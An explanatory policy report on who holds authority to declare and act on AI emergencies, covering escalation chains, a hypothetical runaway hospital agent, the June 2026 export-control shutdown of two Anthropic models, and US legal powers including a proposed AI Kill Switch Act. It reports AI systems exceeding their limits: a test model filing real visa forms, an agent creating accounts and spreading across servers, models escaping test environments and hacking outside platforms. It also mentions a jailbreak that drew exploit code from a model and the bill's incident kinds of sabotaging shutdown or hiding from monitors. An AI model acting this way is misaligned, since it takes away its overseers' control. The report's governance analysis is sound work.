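# Who decides that an AI incident is an emergency: decision rights from technical bodies to political leaders

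## What has to be decided, and by whom, when an AI incident becomes an emergency?

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm or comes close to causing it. Companies and regulators handle most incidents routinely. An engineer finds the fault, fixes it and writes a report. An incident becomes an emergency when the harm is so serious, or spreads so fast, that routine handling cannot keep up and somebody has to take an unusual step, such as cutting thousands of customers off from a model. Governments have long experience with emergencies such as epidemics, bank failures and blackouts, but little with AI emergencies.

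A *decision right* is the recognised authority to make a particular decision. It differs from a right to be consulted or informed. For example, a minister may consult scientists about closing an airport, but only the minister can close it. *Escalation* means passing an incident to a person or body with more authority.

Whether an incident counts as an emergency depends partly on definitions. In October 2026 the AI company Anthropic disclosed that a model under test, which was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form, had found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it. According to Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, the model filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August, and the department processed none of them. Nobody would call that an emergency, but it seems to fit the definition of a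 "control incident" in NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), voluntary guidance from the US agencies for standards, signals intelligence and cybersecurity. The term covers significant actions that an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by itself, using software tools) takes without being instructed to and that break the limits its operator set, whether or not they harm any outsider.

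*Loss of control* is worse. It means that an AI system acts outside what its developer or operator intended, and they cannot reliably stop it. Some definitions are stricter. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) adopts the one in the 2026 International AI Safety Report, under which regaining control must be "either extremely costly or impossible". A government that waited for proof that an incident met this stricter definition would be too late to prevent a catastrophe.

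### Who is involved

*Frontier developers* are the companies that train the most capable AI models. They hold the records of what a model did and, if it runs on their own servers, the means to switch it off. (Once a developer has published a model for anyone to download, it has neither.)

*Technical bodies* are expert organisations that test or monitor AI systems. Britain has the AI Security Institute (AISI). The United States has the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The European Commission's AI Office provides expertise and also supervises general-purpose AI models under the EU AI Act.

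Sector regulators oversee one industry, such as banking or food, and know what breaks when its computers stop. Cabinet crisis committees sit above them and bring together ministers and senior officials. Britain's meets through the Cabinet Office Briefing Rooms, or COBR. *The Amber Book*, the UK government's manual for crises in central government, describes COBR as the mechanism for coordinating the response to acute crises. The American counterpart is the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, whose members advise the President. Many governments also name a *lead department* in advance, a ministry or agency responsible for managing a given kind of emergency. Heads of government have the widest authority of these actors but usually the least technical knowledge.

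### From detection to standing down

An emergency response is a chain of steps, and the knowledge that each step needs tends to sit in a different place.

| Step | What someone has to know | Who usually knows it |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | That a system is behaving oddly | The developer, or the owner of the affected network |
| Verify | Whether the report is true and an AI system is the cause | Developer and network owners; technical bodies if they have access |
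| Assess severity | How much harm, how fast it spreads, whether anyone can undo it | Hospitals, banks and other victims; sector regulators |
| Recommend | Which measures would work, and what else they would break | Technical bodies and regulators, each in part |
| Decide | What the law allows; the cost of acting and of waiting | Ministers, agency heads or company executives, with their lawyers |
| Carry out | Where the system runs and how to stop it | Developers, cloud providers, network owners |
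| Review | Whether the measure works and whom it hurts | The same companies, regulators and outside investigators |
| Stand down | Whether the threat has gone or only gone quiet | Developers and technical bodies, often without certainty |

*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) suggests testing such a chain by supposing that an unreleased model copies itself onto rented cloud computers today, then asking who would detect it, which agency would be responsible, whom that agency should consult and what legal powers could stop the model. In the paper's pilot study, some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 government capabilities examined, and none of the 12 had a substitute, so the response would fail if any one were missing. The research team produced the ratings itself, covered only a fifth of its full list and treats the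 numbers as tentative.

Detection rests mainly with the companies. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a study from the research organisation RAND, found that it depends on tests before release and developers' own monitoring afterwards, with limited checking by outsiders. That monitoring can be slow. In another episode that Hoefer describes, an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. Anthropic did not notice until late September, so for about two months nobody had anything to escalate. It told the police in early October.

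Verification is hard because a computer intrusion can look much the same whether a foreign army, a criminal or a runaway AI agent is behind it. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four exercises in which current and former US officials and policy analysts played the Principals Committee. In the scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones and utilities had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and the players did not know who had launched it. They considered an attack by China an act of war, but they wanted China's rapid help in locking down networks if an AI agent was responsible. They could not prepare for both at once, and they expected to depend on the owners of the affected networks for information. Confirmation that AI agents were responsible came a week later in the scenario. A two-hour game is weak evidence of what a President would do, but it is decent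 evidence of what information experienced people would find they lacked.

An incident's severity rating often determines who takes charge, even though it looks like a technical measurement. The British Government Communication Service's *Crisis communications operating model* has three levels of emergency. At the lowest, the lead department commands the response and COBR typically does not meet. Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for an emergency response to loss of control over AI.

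Existing reporting thresholds can be met too late, after serious harm has occurred. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) point to California's frontier AI law, SB 53, which uses figures of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. They would escalate a few kinds of event immediately, before anyone can show harm: help with weapons of mass destruction, theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and a developer's loss of control. Even good criteria fail if nobody has the data to check whether they have been met. When Gomez and colleagues applied their own criteria to ten incidents, five qualified for international escalation, but the one they classed as loss of control qualified only for an alert.

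The person who decides to shut down an AI system can seldom do it personally. A minister who wants a model to go offline, as two of Anthropic's did in June 2026, needs engineers to take it down. In all four RAND exercises, the players wanted to shut down particular systems, thought the US government was poor at doing so, and expected to need the companies that build and run them. Responsibilities in such an emergency are still unsettled. After a May 2026 workshop with more than 400 participants, the US standards agency NIST listed the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users among the matters that still need clarifying (*Workshop on SI Incident Management*, 2026).

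Standing down gets the least attention, but if officials lift restrictions too early, they can undo the whole response. Gruetzemacher separates containing an AI system from neutralising it, because a contained system may have left dormant copies on other machines. The pressure to lift restrictions will be strong, since people lose money or go without care every hour they last. The authority to end a measure therefore needs to be assigned as much as the authority to begin it.

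### Notifying, recommending, declaring and ordering

People often run these four acts together, but a body can hold the right to perform one of them and lack the others.

Notifying another body of an incident is a separate decision from coordinating the response. Britain's Food Standards Agency decides when to alert the COBR Unit to a food emergency, but under the agency's *Incident management plan*, the Cabinet Office decides whether central government should coordinate the response. AI law has so far concentrated on notification. California, New York and the EU all require incident reports, but "reporting is not response", as The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI emergencies, says on its *AI Security Policy* page. Ortega (2025), in *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposes a regime for the United States that separates the two. The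 developer would notify an agency immediately, and within 24 hours at most, and the agency would then coordinate containment if it saw the need.

A *recommendation* is formal advice to declare an emergency or to act, which the decision-maker may be free to reject. Under international health law, for example, countries notify the World Health Organization of unusual outbreaks and an Emergency Committee of experts only advises, while the organisation's Director-General determines whether an international emergency exists (Pan American Health Organization [PAHO], 2023).

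A *declaration* is an official act stating that an emergency exists, and it often unlocks legal powers or money. The Director-General of the World Health Organization can declare an emergency and issue temporary recommendations to governments, but cannot close borders.

An *emergency order* is a binding instruction to act, such as an instruction to shut down a model. It may or may not require an emergency declaration first. For example, a stock exchange can halt trading for everyone who trades there when prices fall past a set limit, though it has no authority to declare a national emergency. California may gain the power to issue emergency orders over AI. Newsroom America's *Newsom Unveils Plan for Emergency AI Shutdown Powers and Mandatory Safety Standards* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations that would let the state order an immediate shutdown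 in an emergency. The recommendations are not law. Whoever drafts such a law has to decide whether to require a declaration first, since requiring one could delay a shutdown by several hours.

### One Saturday night, four arrangements

In a hypothetical case, a software supplier has installed an AI agent to manage beds at a large hospital. At 9:40 on a Saturday evening, the night IT manager finds that the agent has created new accounts for itself and is running on servers it should not be using. The supplier runs the same agent at two banks, and by 10:30 card payments there are failing. The agent depends on a frontier developer's model, which it reaches over the internet. Nobody has died, and nobody knows whether a criminal is controlling the agent.

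The hospital manager calls the supplier, and the supplier calls the developer's on-call engineer. The hospital also calls the health regulator, while the banks call the bank supervisor. The chain can stop here, because each regulator has what looks like a modest IT failure, and nobody will know there is a spreading agent to escalate unless someone compares the reports. Gomez and colleagues note that EU financial rules make firms group incidents that share a root cause, but that would combine the banks' reports without including the hospital's. They also found that SB 53 has no provision for combining incidents. A deadline might not help either, since even Ortega's strict rule has an outer limit of Sunday night.

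Suppose the developer's engineer reaches the duty officer at the national AI institute, who makes the connection at 11:00. The obvious measure is to order the developer to cut off the model for every customer in the country. That would probably stop the agent, but it would also disable whatever else hospitals use the model for.

If experts advise and a politician decides, the duty officer must now find the lead department, which might be health or finance. Under the UK government's *The Roles of Lead Government Departments, Devolved Administrations and Other Public Bodies*, the Cabinet Office advises the Prime Minister on which department should lead, and itself leads where necessary until the choice is confirmed. So the officer calls the Cabinet Office, which convenes the crisis committee, and at 1:30 in the morning the Prime Minister hears a three-minute summary of what took the engineer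 an hour to explain. The process can stall if a department thinks the problem belongs to another, or if a minister wants a certainty that nobody can supply. Meetings also tie up the people who should be disconnecting servers. The Institute for Government's *COBR (COBRA)* cites Andy Hayman, a former senior police officer, who warned that too many COBR meetings would leave operational staff "running around servicing meetings". The process loses hours but provides accountability, since the person who turned off hospital software must answer to Parliament for it.

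If the head of the institute instead decides alone, the duty officer makes one call and the order goes out before midnight, from someone who understands the model. That person may know very little about hospital wards, but the RAND players, a broader group, could not estimate the side effects of their own emergency measures either. Voters cannot remove the head of an institute, and the developer's lawyers may challenge a testing body's right to give orders. This version of the chain is most likely to stop there. Chatham House, the London policy institute, observes that decisions in a crisis can be rapid where people recognise the authority behind them, and that responses "fragment or stall" where they contest it. Its paper *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) therefore recommends preparing AI institutes for formal crisis roles in advance, though a formal role could still be advisory.

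A *two-key rule*, also called dual-key, makes an action depend on the separate consent of two or more people or bodies. Suppose the institute and the health ministry must both agree to an order, and the institute consents at 11:30. If the ministry's night official refuses because forty hospitals read their drug charts through the same model, or is asleep and misses the call, no order is issued. This arrangement draws on the most expertise, and the second key offers some protection against a false alarm, depending on how independently the two bodies judge. But the decision has to wait for the slowest body, and if patients die each body can blame the other. A body that only has to be consulted cannot block the action. In the British food plan, the Cabinet Office decides "in consultation with" the Prime Minister's office and the lead department, so on paper it can act without their agreement,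 though an official would probably be reluctant to overrule the Prime Minister's office.

The fastest arrangement lets a subordinate act first under *pre-delegated authority*, which is permission given in advance to act under stated conditions without asking again. A higher authority can then confirm the decision, which is called *ratification*. The duty officer has a written instruction to order the model cut off for up to twelve hours if an agent is spreading between organisations and its operator cannot stop it within half an hour. The order goes out at 11:05, and the officer then calls the director, who calls the minister. On Sunday morning the minister ratifies the order or cancels it. The drawbacks are that a junior official acts on thin evidence, with less expertise than any committee would have, and that the minister reviews the outage only after it has happened. The process can stall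 if the supplier keeps promising to have the agent under control in ten more minutes, so that the condition is never quite met, or if the officer, afraid of damaging their career, phones the director first and waits.

Gruetzemacher proposes matching the arrangement to the kind of incident. Accidents would call for automatic "circuit-breakers", modelled on market halts and emergency reactor shutdowns, while an AI system that works against its operators would call for deliberate, authorised escalation. The distinction is sensible, but nobody can apply it at 11:05 on Saturday, because nobody knows which kind of incident this is. Even so, it is reasonable to delegate a twelve-hour cut-off that the minister can reverse. It is much harder to justify letting a duty officer shut down the power supply, a step that Gruetzemacher reserves for the gravest class of incident and that could kill patients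 on life support.

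## Who decided to take two Anthropic models offline in June 2026?

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the order that led Anthropic to take Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 offline on the night of Friday 12 June 2026. According to a US official cited in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), Lutnick called the company at President Trump's direction. The government had never before forced a frontier developer to withdraw a model. Most public information about the decision comes from unnamed officials and unnamed people close to Anthropic, who contradict each other on several points.

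### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released both models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on Tuesday 9 June. They share one underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block dangerous requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of partners could use it, for defensive cybersecurity. A source close to the company said in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) that Anthropic had told the government about the release several times beforehand and nobody objected. Another source said in Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* that the government had approved the release.

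Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and hosts its models. That week Amazon's researchers found a "jailbreak" in Fable 5, a way of prompting a model that gets round its safeguards. They got it to identify software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Amazon told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then brought up the jailbreak with White House officials on Thursday 11 June, on a call about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did so the same day. He added that the cyber capabilities of all frontier models worried him, including those of other companies. According to Axios, at least five other companies also called senior officials that evening and the next morning.

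The warning therefore came through the Treasury, although the Commerce Department houses both CAISI and the export-control office. Bessent was a sensible person to tell because he had been leading the administration's response to Mythos out of concern for the financial system. But Jassy seems to have reached him through a chance conversation rather than a reporting procedure.

Accounts of Friday diverge from the start. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. A source at the company said the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern time, gave it 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", and offered no details. The deadline passed with the models still running. Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access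 to Fable 5* (2026). (The law firm note Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) attaches the 90 minutes to the letter, but on the company source's account they belong to the earlier phone call.)

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, read the letter, realised that it meant taking the models offline, and rang Lutnick back. Lutnick said that was the goal, the US official told Axios. Users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

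### A licence requirement used as an off switch

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, can send one to a single company to tell it that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. The requirement takes effect immediately, without the public notice and comment that normally precede a new rule. BIS does not publish these letters. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that BIS has used them fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

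Lutnick's letter leaked, and the text in Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) requires Anthropic to get a licence before transferring either model to any other country "or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two legal grounds Lutnick relied on. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A regulation under the Act allows BIS to require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Neither ground requires a declared emergency, so in this report's terms Lutnick issued an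 emergency order without a declaration.

The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States as well as abroad, because the "deemed export" rule treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign national in the country as exporting it to that person's home country. Anthropic would therefore have had to exclude a French student in Boston as well as users in France, and some of its own engineers. The order took effect at once and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off all users.

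If the official's account of Lutnick's reply is right, the government wanted that result and used the wording about foreign nationals to get it. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, similarly says the application to foreigners was most likely a by-product of the only legal tool immediately available.

It is doubtful that export controls cover access to a hosted model. The user sends a prompt and receives an answer, while the model's weights stay on the developer's servers. BIS advised industry in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Commerce could argue that access releases the technology because a rival can "distil" a model by training a new one on its answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument weak, because the rules do not treat sharing a program's machine-readable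 code as a deemed export, even though an engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, is more sympathetic and calls the authority plausible. Export rules cover information needed to develop or use controlled items, and some of a model's answers, such as help with a cyberattack, might qualify. But to justify a ban on all foreign access on that basis, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters were inadequate, which was in dispute. One customer, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June.

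### Who assessed, who recommended and who decided

Lutnick made the formal decision, but Trump's role is less clear. The official described Trump as directing the phone call in which Lutnick told Amodei that a letter was coming. This suggests that Trump approved of the order, but it does not show who first proposed it.

No formal recommendation is public. The closest thing to one is a Washington Post report, relayed by Herrera and Nolan, that the National Security Agency (NSA) was pushing for emergency export controls even before Fable's release. Anthropic had been widening access to Mythos, and officials suspected that one recipient, a South Korean telecommunications company, had ties to China. Officials considered controls at that time but held off when Anthropic revoked the company's access, according to *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration's Anthropic restrictions* (Duncan,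 2026). Amazon's report may therefore have triggered a measure that part of the government already wanted. That would help explain why Lutnick also restricted Mythos 5, even though the jailbreak concerned Fable's safeguards and the public could not use Mythos 5 anyway.

Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, gave the government's fullest account of the assessment in July, when he testified to the House Committee on Foreign Affairs. S&P Global (2026) reports him saying that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on "our evaluation" of the dangers of letting the model spread. He would neither confirm nor deny that Jassy had raised concerns. When members pressed him on whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that the assessment was handled elsewhere in the Commerce Department, and named CAISI. He also said that the order had gone through no interagency review and needed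 none. The State, Defense and Energy departments review export licence applications, but they do not have to approve an is-informed letter.

Kessler told the committee which body does assessments, but not what CAISI had found about this jailbreak or whether it had found anything before the letter went out. An official told Axios that the government ran its own tests once it was clear that the problem needed attention. Less than a day passed between Jassy's call to Bessent and the 90-minute ultimatum. That is enough time for a quick check, since a researcher at Britain's AISI said his team had jailbroken Fable 5 within a few hours of getting access, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026). It is not much time to judge how dangerous the jailbreak would be in practice.

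Anthropic disputes that the jailbreak was dangerous at all. In its later tests, less capable models, including a Chinese one, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, even its own small Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one exploit. Anthropic showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, a security executive, who told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line" with its contents. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". The public evidence favours Anthropic here, but most of it comes from Anthropic, and the government's tests might show something else.

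Four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick for those tests on 18 June, in a letter that the Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo published as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked who had carried out the evaluations, when anyone in government first raised concerns with Anthropic, and whether the department held other companies' models to the same standard. They also asked what criteria would have to be met to restore public access and "who in the administration decides". Kessler answered very few of these questions in his testimony a month later.

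### Whether Anthropic's leaders were reachable, and whether they listened

A US official familiar with Friday's calls said in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that the company had claimed Amodei was at a wellness retreat and could not be reached. A source close to Anthropic denied there was a retreat and said its executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes. No call log is public, but the other official told Axios that Lutnick spoke to Amodei before the letter arrived. If so, any delay ended before the government issued its order.

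Whether Anthropic took the problem seriously is harder to settle, because the accounts conflict. According to Tom's Hardware, Sacks wrote that the administration had asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, that Amodei declined, and that the government then acted "reluctantly". A source familiar with the government's thinking complained to Axios of a "lack of seriousness" and said none of this would have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access. The source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company never refused to fix anything, and that the first call contained no details, only a request to take Fable down within 90 minutes.

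Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, concludes that the two accounts cannot both be true (Krikorian, in *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*). They conflict over whether the government offered Anthropic the choice of repairing the model instead of withdrawing it. They agree that officials wanted the model down, that Anthropic argued the jailbreak was minor, and that the model was still running when the letter came. An official who believed that Fable had become a weapon could easily hear Anthropic's argument as a refusal. For Anthropic, it was a natural reply to a demand to cut off a huge number of users on evidence it had not seen.

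### Restoring access took more people than cutting it off

Anthropic's engineers went to Washington that weekend. They wanted to show that they had already solved the problem, but CAISI and the NSA judged the first changes inadequate and asked for more, the US official told Axios. The Treasury, the National Cyber Director and the White House science office joined the technical talks, and the heads of various agencies gradually approved the changes. Several agencies therefore had to agree before the restriction was lifted, although one department had imposed it without formally consulting the others.

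Nobody had told Anthropic clearly what would end the restriction. On 12 June an administration official said in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) that the model had to stay locked down, perhaps for a few weeks, until the government had hardened its national security systems. Anthropic could do nothing about that condition, but a day later Sacks gave one it could act on, saying the administration wanted to lift the controls as soon as Anthropic patched the jailbreak.

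On 26 June Lutnick wrote that he had "determined that appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5 (Reddie 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). On 30 June he withdrew the controls altogether, citing BIS's evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the models in an announcement quoted by Fox Business (*Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Fable 5 became available again worldwide on 1 July, while Mythos 5 came back first for a set of US organisations.

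By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless coding requests. It had also promised the government earlier access to new models and quick notice of serious jailbreaks. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If Anthropic reported CAISI's view accurately, the government's own technical body rated the original safeguards more highly than the order implied.

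### Criticism and defence

Ten days before the letter, Trump had signed an executive order that set up a voluntary process for reviewing new models. Critics saw the sudden switch to a binding ban as improvisation. Alex Stamos, who organised an open letter from more than 80 security specialists, compared the ban with grounding an aircraft. He told Hendrix (2026), in *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos Export Ban*, that Boeing knows which rule it has broken and what it must do to fly again, whereas Anthropic had no written standard to meet. Krikorian objects that there was no published threshold, no independent review and no way to contest the decision.

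The order also applied only to Anthropic, which was already in a dispute with the administration. The Pentagon had blacklisted the company earlier in the year after it refused to allow its models to be used for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the new controls. An administration official told Axios that other models fell below the bar set by Mythos. That is a coherent reason to treat Mythos differently, but a weaker one for taking Fable offline over a jailbreak if, as Anthropic found, the jailbreak yielded only what ordinary models can do.

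The people who lost access abroad included defenders. The British MP Tom Tugendhat said that dozens of British hospitals and companies had lost it overnight, and a European Commission spokesperson said such measures "should not be discriminatory against partners". The damage could have been much worse, but Fable had been public for only a few days, not long enough for many organisations to depend on it. Stamos thought that pulling an established model such as Claude Opus 4.8 would have brought down company systems around the world.

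The government's best argument is speed. A credible company had warned it about a model that might help attackers, and the letter let it act within a day, when ordinary rule-making would have taken far longer. It says that it evaluated the risk itself and used compulsion only after a request had failed. The models came back with an additional safeguard. Kessler also sees a lasting benefit, because developers now know that BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they ignore the voluntary process.

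The need to act quickly can justify a short letter on a Friday evening, but it does not explain why the government still had not published its reasons weeks later. The added safeguards do not show that a shutdown was necessary either, because Anthropic might have built the same classifier while the model stayed online. Anthropic does not contest the power itself, and said in its statement that night that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

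## Who can recommend and who can order emergency action in the United States?

Congress has not given any American official a power specifically for stopping a dangerous AI model. Technical agencies can test models and give advice. The President can declare a national emergency and draw on older statutes about sanctions and industrial production, but these are poorly suited to stopping a running model. The Commerce Secretary can use export controls, as Lutnick did in June. Since July, members of Congress and the governor of California have made five proposals for an emergency power. The proposals differ on who should hold it, and none is law.

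### What the technical agencies may do

CAISI is the agency best placed to judge whether a model is dangerous, but it has no power to issue orders. It is a division of NIST and grew out of the US AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration set up in 2023, according to American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*. Congress has never passed a statute specifically for it. Developers let it test their models voluntarily. If it finds a model's safeguards too weak, it can tell the developer and the Commerce Secretary, but either may ignore the advice.

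In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would write CAISI into law as the government's technical authority on frontier AI. Developers would have to publish their safety plans but would not need approval to release a model. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a different framework, under which CAISI would have to evaluate every frontier model before release. CAISI still could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline.

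The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, can issue emergency directives only to civilian federal agencies. Federal information-security law gives the department this power when an agency faces a known or reasonably suspected threat, and CISA runs the system. In early 2024, it gave agencies about two days to disconnect remote-access products made by the company Ivanti because attackers were exploiting them. A similar directive could make the Department of Agriculture stop using an AI model overnight. It would not bind the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies, the model's developer, or a hospital or bank that used the model. CISA can warn and help private companies and subpoena some information, but it cannot order them to switch a model off.

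### What the President may do

Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, the President can declare a national emergency without anyone else's agreement, and the Act does not define "emergency". The declaration lapses after a year unless the President renews it. Congress can end it sooner by a joint resolution, which the President can veto. A declaration lets the President use powers in more than a hundred other statutes, but he has to name the ones he intends to use. The Act itself gives him no power over companies, so a declaration alone would not oblige a developer to do anything.

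Presidents most often pair an emergency declaration with the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, the basis of most American sanctions. The Act applies to an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or largely from abroad, and it lets the President block transactions in which a foreign country or national has an interest. He could use it to stop Americans from using a Chinese company's hosted model, or to cut off an American model's foreign customers. It is poorly suited to an American model that goes wrong in an American data centre. Government lawyers might point to foreign customers or victims to justify using it, but they would also have to deal with the Act's exception for "informational materials". Federal judges relied partly on that exception in 2020 when they blocked Trump's ban on TikTok, and a developer could argue that it also covers a chatbot's answers.

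The President can use the Defense Production Act of 1950 without declaring a national emergency. The Act lets him make companies give priority to orders that serve national defence, a term that includes protecting critical infrastructure, and allocate materials, services and facilities. The Biden administration relied on it in 2023 when it told developers of the largest models to report their training runs and safety tests. To stop a model, the President would have to claim that he was allocating its computers to some other use, which would strain an Act that Congress wrote to make companies supply things. The Act is better suited to making a developer keep serving a model to a federal customer.

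The Communications Act of 1934 also gives the President a blunter power. A President who proclaims a war or the threat of one can close facilities for wire communication, which might include a data centre's network links. But closing those links would cut off everything else in the building.

A President can sign a declaration within an hour, but it would take longer to find a statute that covers the model in question and would survive a lawsuit.

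### A voluntary review with unpublished tests

The voluntary review of new models before release is based on Trump's order of 2 June 2026, which the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* calls an executive order on AI security. An executive order directs federal agencies and cannot bind a private company unless a statute or constitutional power authorizes it to, so a developer may decline the review or release a model that did badly in it. Kessler's remark in July that BIS has other tools suggests declining could still be unwise.

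The government has not published the framework for the tests. There is a case for keeping parts of it secret, because a list of cyberattack tests would show attackers what to try and might tempt developers to train their models to pass. But outsiders also cannot see which results officials would treat as alarming, which official would be told, or whether the testers may recommend a delay. A developer whose model fails a test cannot know which official will contact it. The government could publish these details without helping an attacker.

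### The AI Kill Switch Act, clause by clause

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917, in the House on 23 July. The bill came days after news that an OpenAI model had broken out of a test and hacked another company, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

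The bill would first require large developers to maintain the technical means to stop a model from answering, cut off particular users or shut the model down. They would also have to report serious incidents within 15 days. When writing the detailed rules, the Department of Homeland Security would also consider milder steps, such as slowing a model down, disabling one capability or moving hospitals and power companies to an earlier version.

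Under the bill, the Secretary of Homeland Security could issue an emergency order, "acting through" CISA's director and "in consultation with" the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. The Secretary would not need the consent of the officials consulted, and could shut down a model even if the Commerce Secretary said it was safe. The bill sets no form or deadline for consulting, so a phone call to each would probably be enough, which would allow a quick decision. But CAISI has no role of its own in the bill, and its findings would inform the decision only if the Commerce Secretary passed them on or somebody at CISA asked for them.

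An order requires a "covered incident", of which there are four kinds:

- an AI system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down;
- its unintended conduct kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of economic damage;
- it conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- it enters a "loss-of-control scenario", meaning that it pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

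Only the second kind requires any harm, and its thresholds are far lower than the 50 casualties or $1 billion in California's SB 53. The fourth is very broad. It covers a model that changes its own safety restrictions without permission or disobeys an instruction in a "high-stakes context", even if people can still stop the system. The runaway hospital agent described earlier would probably qualify from the moment the night manager found it, if its developer was large enough for the bill to apply. Many minor malfunctions might also qualify, although the Secretary's response would have to be proportionate.

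The bill is also narrow in that the Secretary can issue an emergency order only after determining that an incident "has occurred". A "credible risk" of an incident is enough only for milder measures. Suppose that engineers find convincing evidence on Friday that a model will be able to copy itself out of the company's servers by Sunday. The Secretary would have to wait unless the model had already hidden something or broken a rule. The bill would not have authorised the June shutdown either, because a jailbreak that researchers find and report is not one of the four incidents. Requiring a past incident prevents officials from punishing a company based only on a prediction, but it also excludes the cases where acting early would help most.

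Lieu and Moran also excluded anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", so the OpenAI incident might not count. OpenAI said in a blog post, quoted by Roll Call, that it "occurred during an internal evaluation" that prompts models to attempt advanced attacks. Its lawyers could argue that this was plainly structured testing, which the bill doesn't define. The government's lawyers could answer that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and that the servers of Hugging Face, the company the model attacked, were not one. They would still have to show that the model pursued an unintended goal, even though OpenAI had asked it to break into systems, but not Hugging Face's. The government's reading suits the purpose of the bill better, but OpenAI's fits the wording at least as well, so a Secretary might hesitate to base an emergency order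 on the government's reading.

The drafters probably did not foresee the problem, because their text is dated 13 July and Hugging Face announced the attack that same week. Such cases are hardly rare now. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), an announcement from the Governor of California, refers to dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped their testing environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. Limiting the exclusion to conduct that stays inside the test environment would solve most of the problem.

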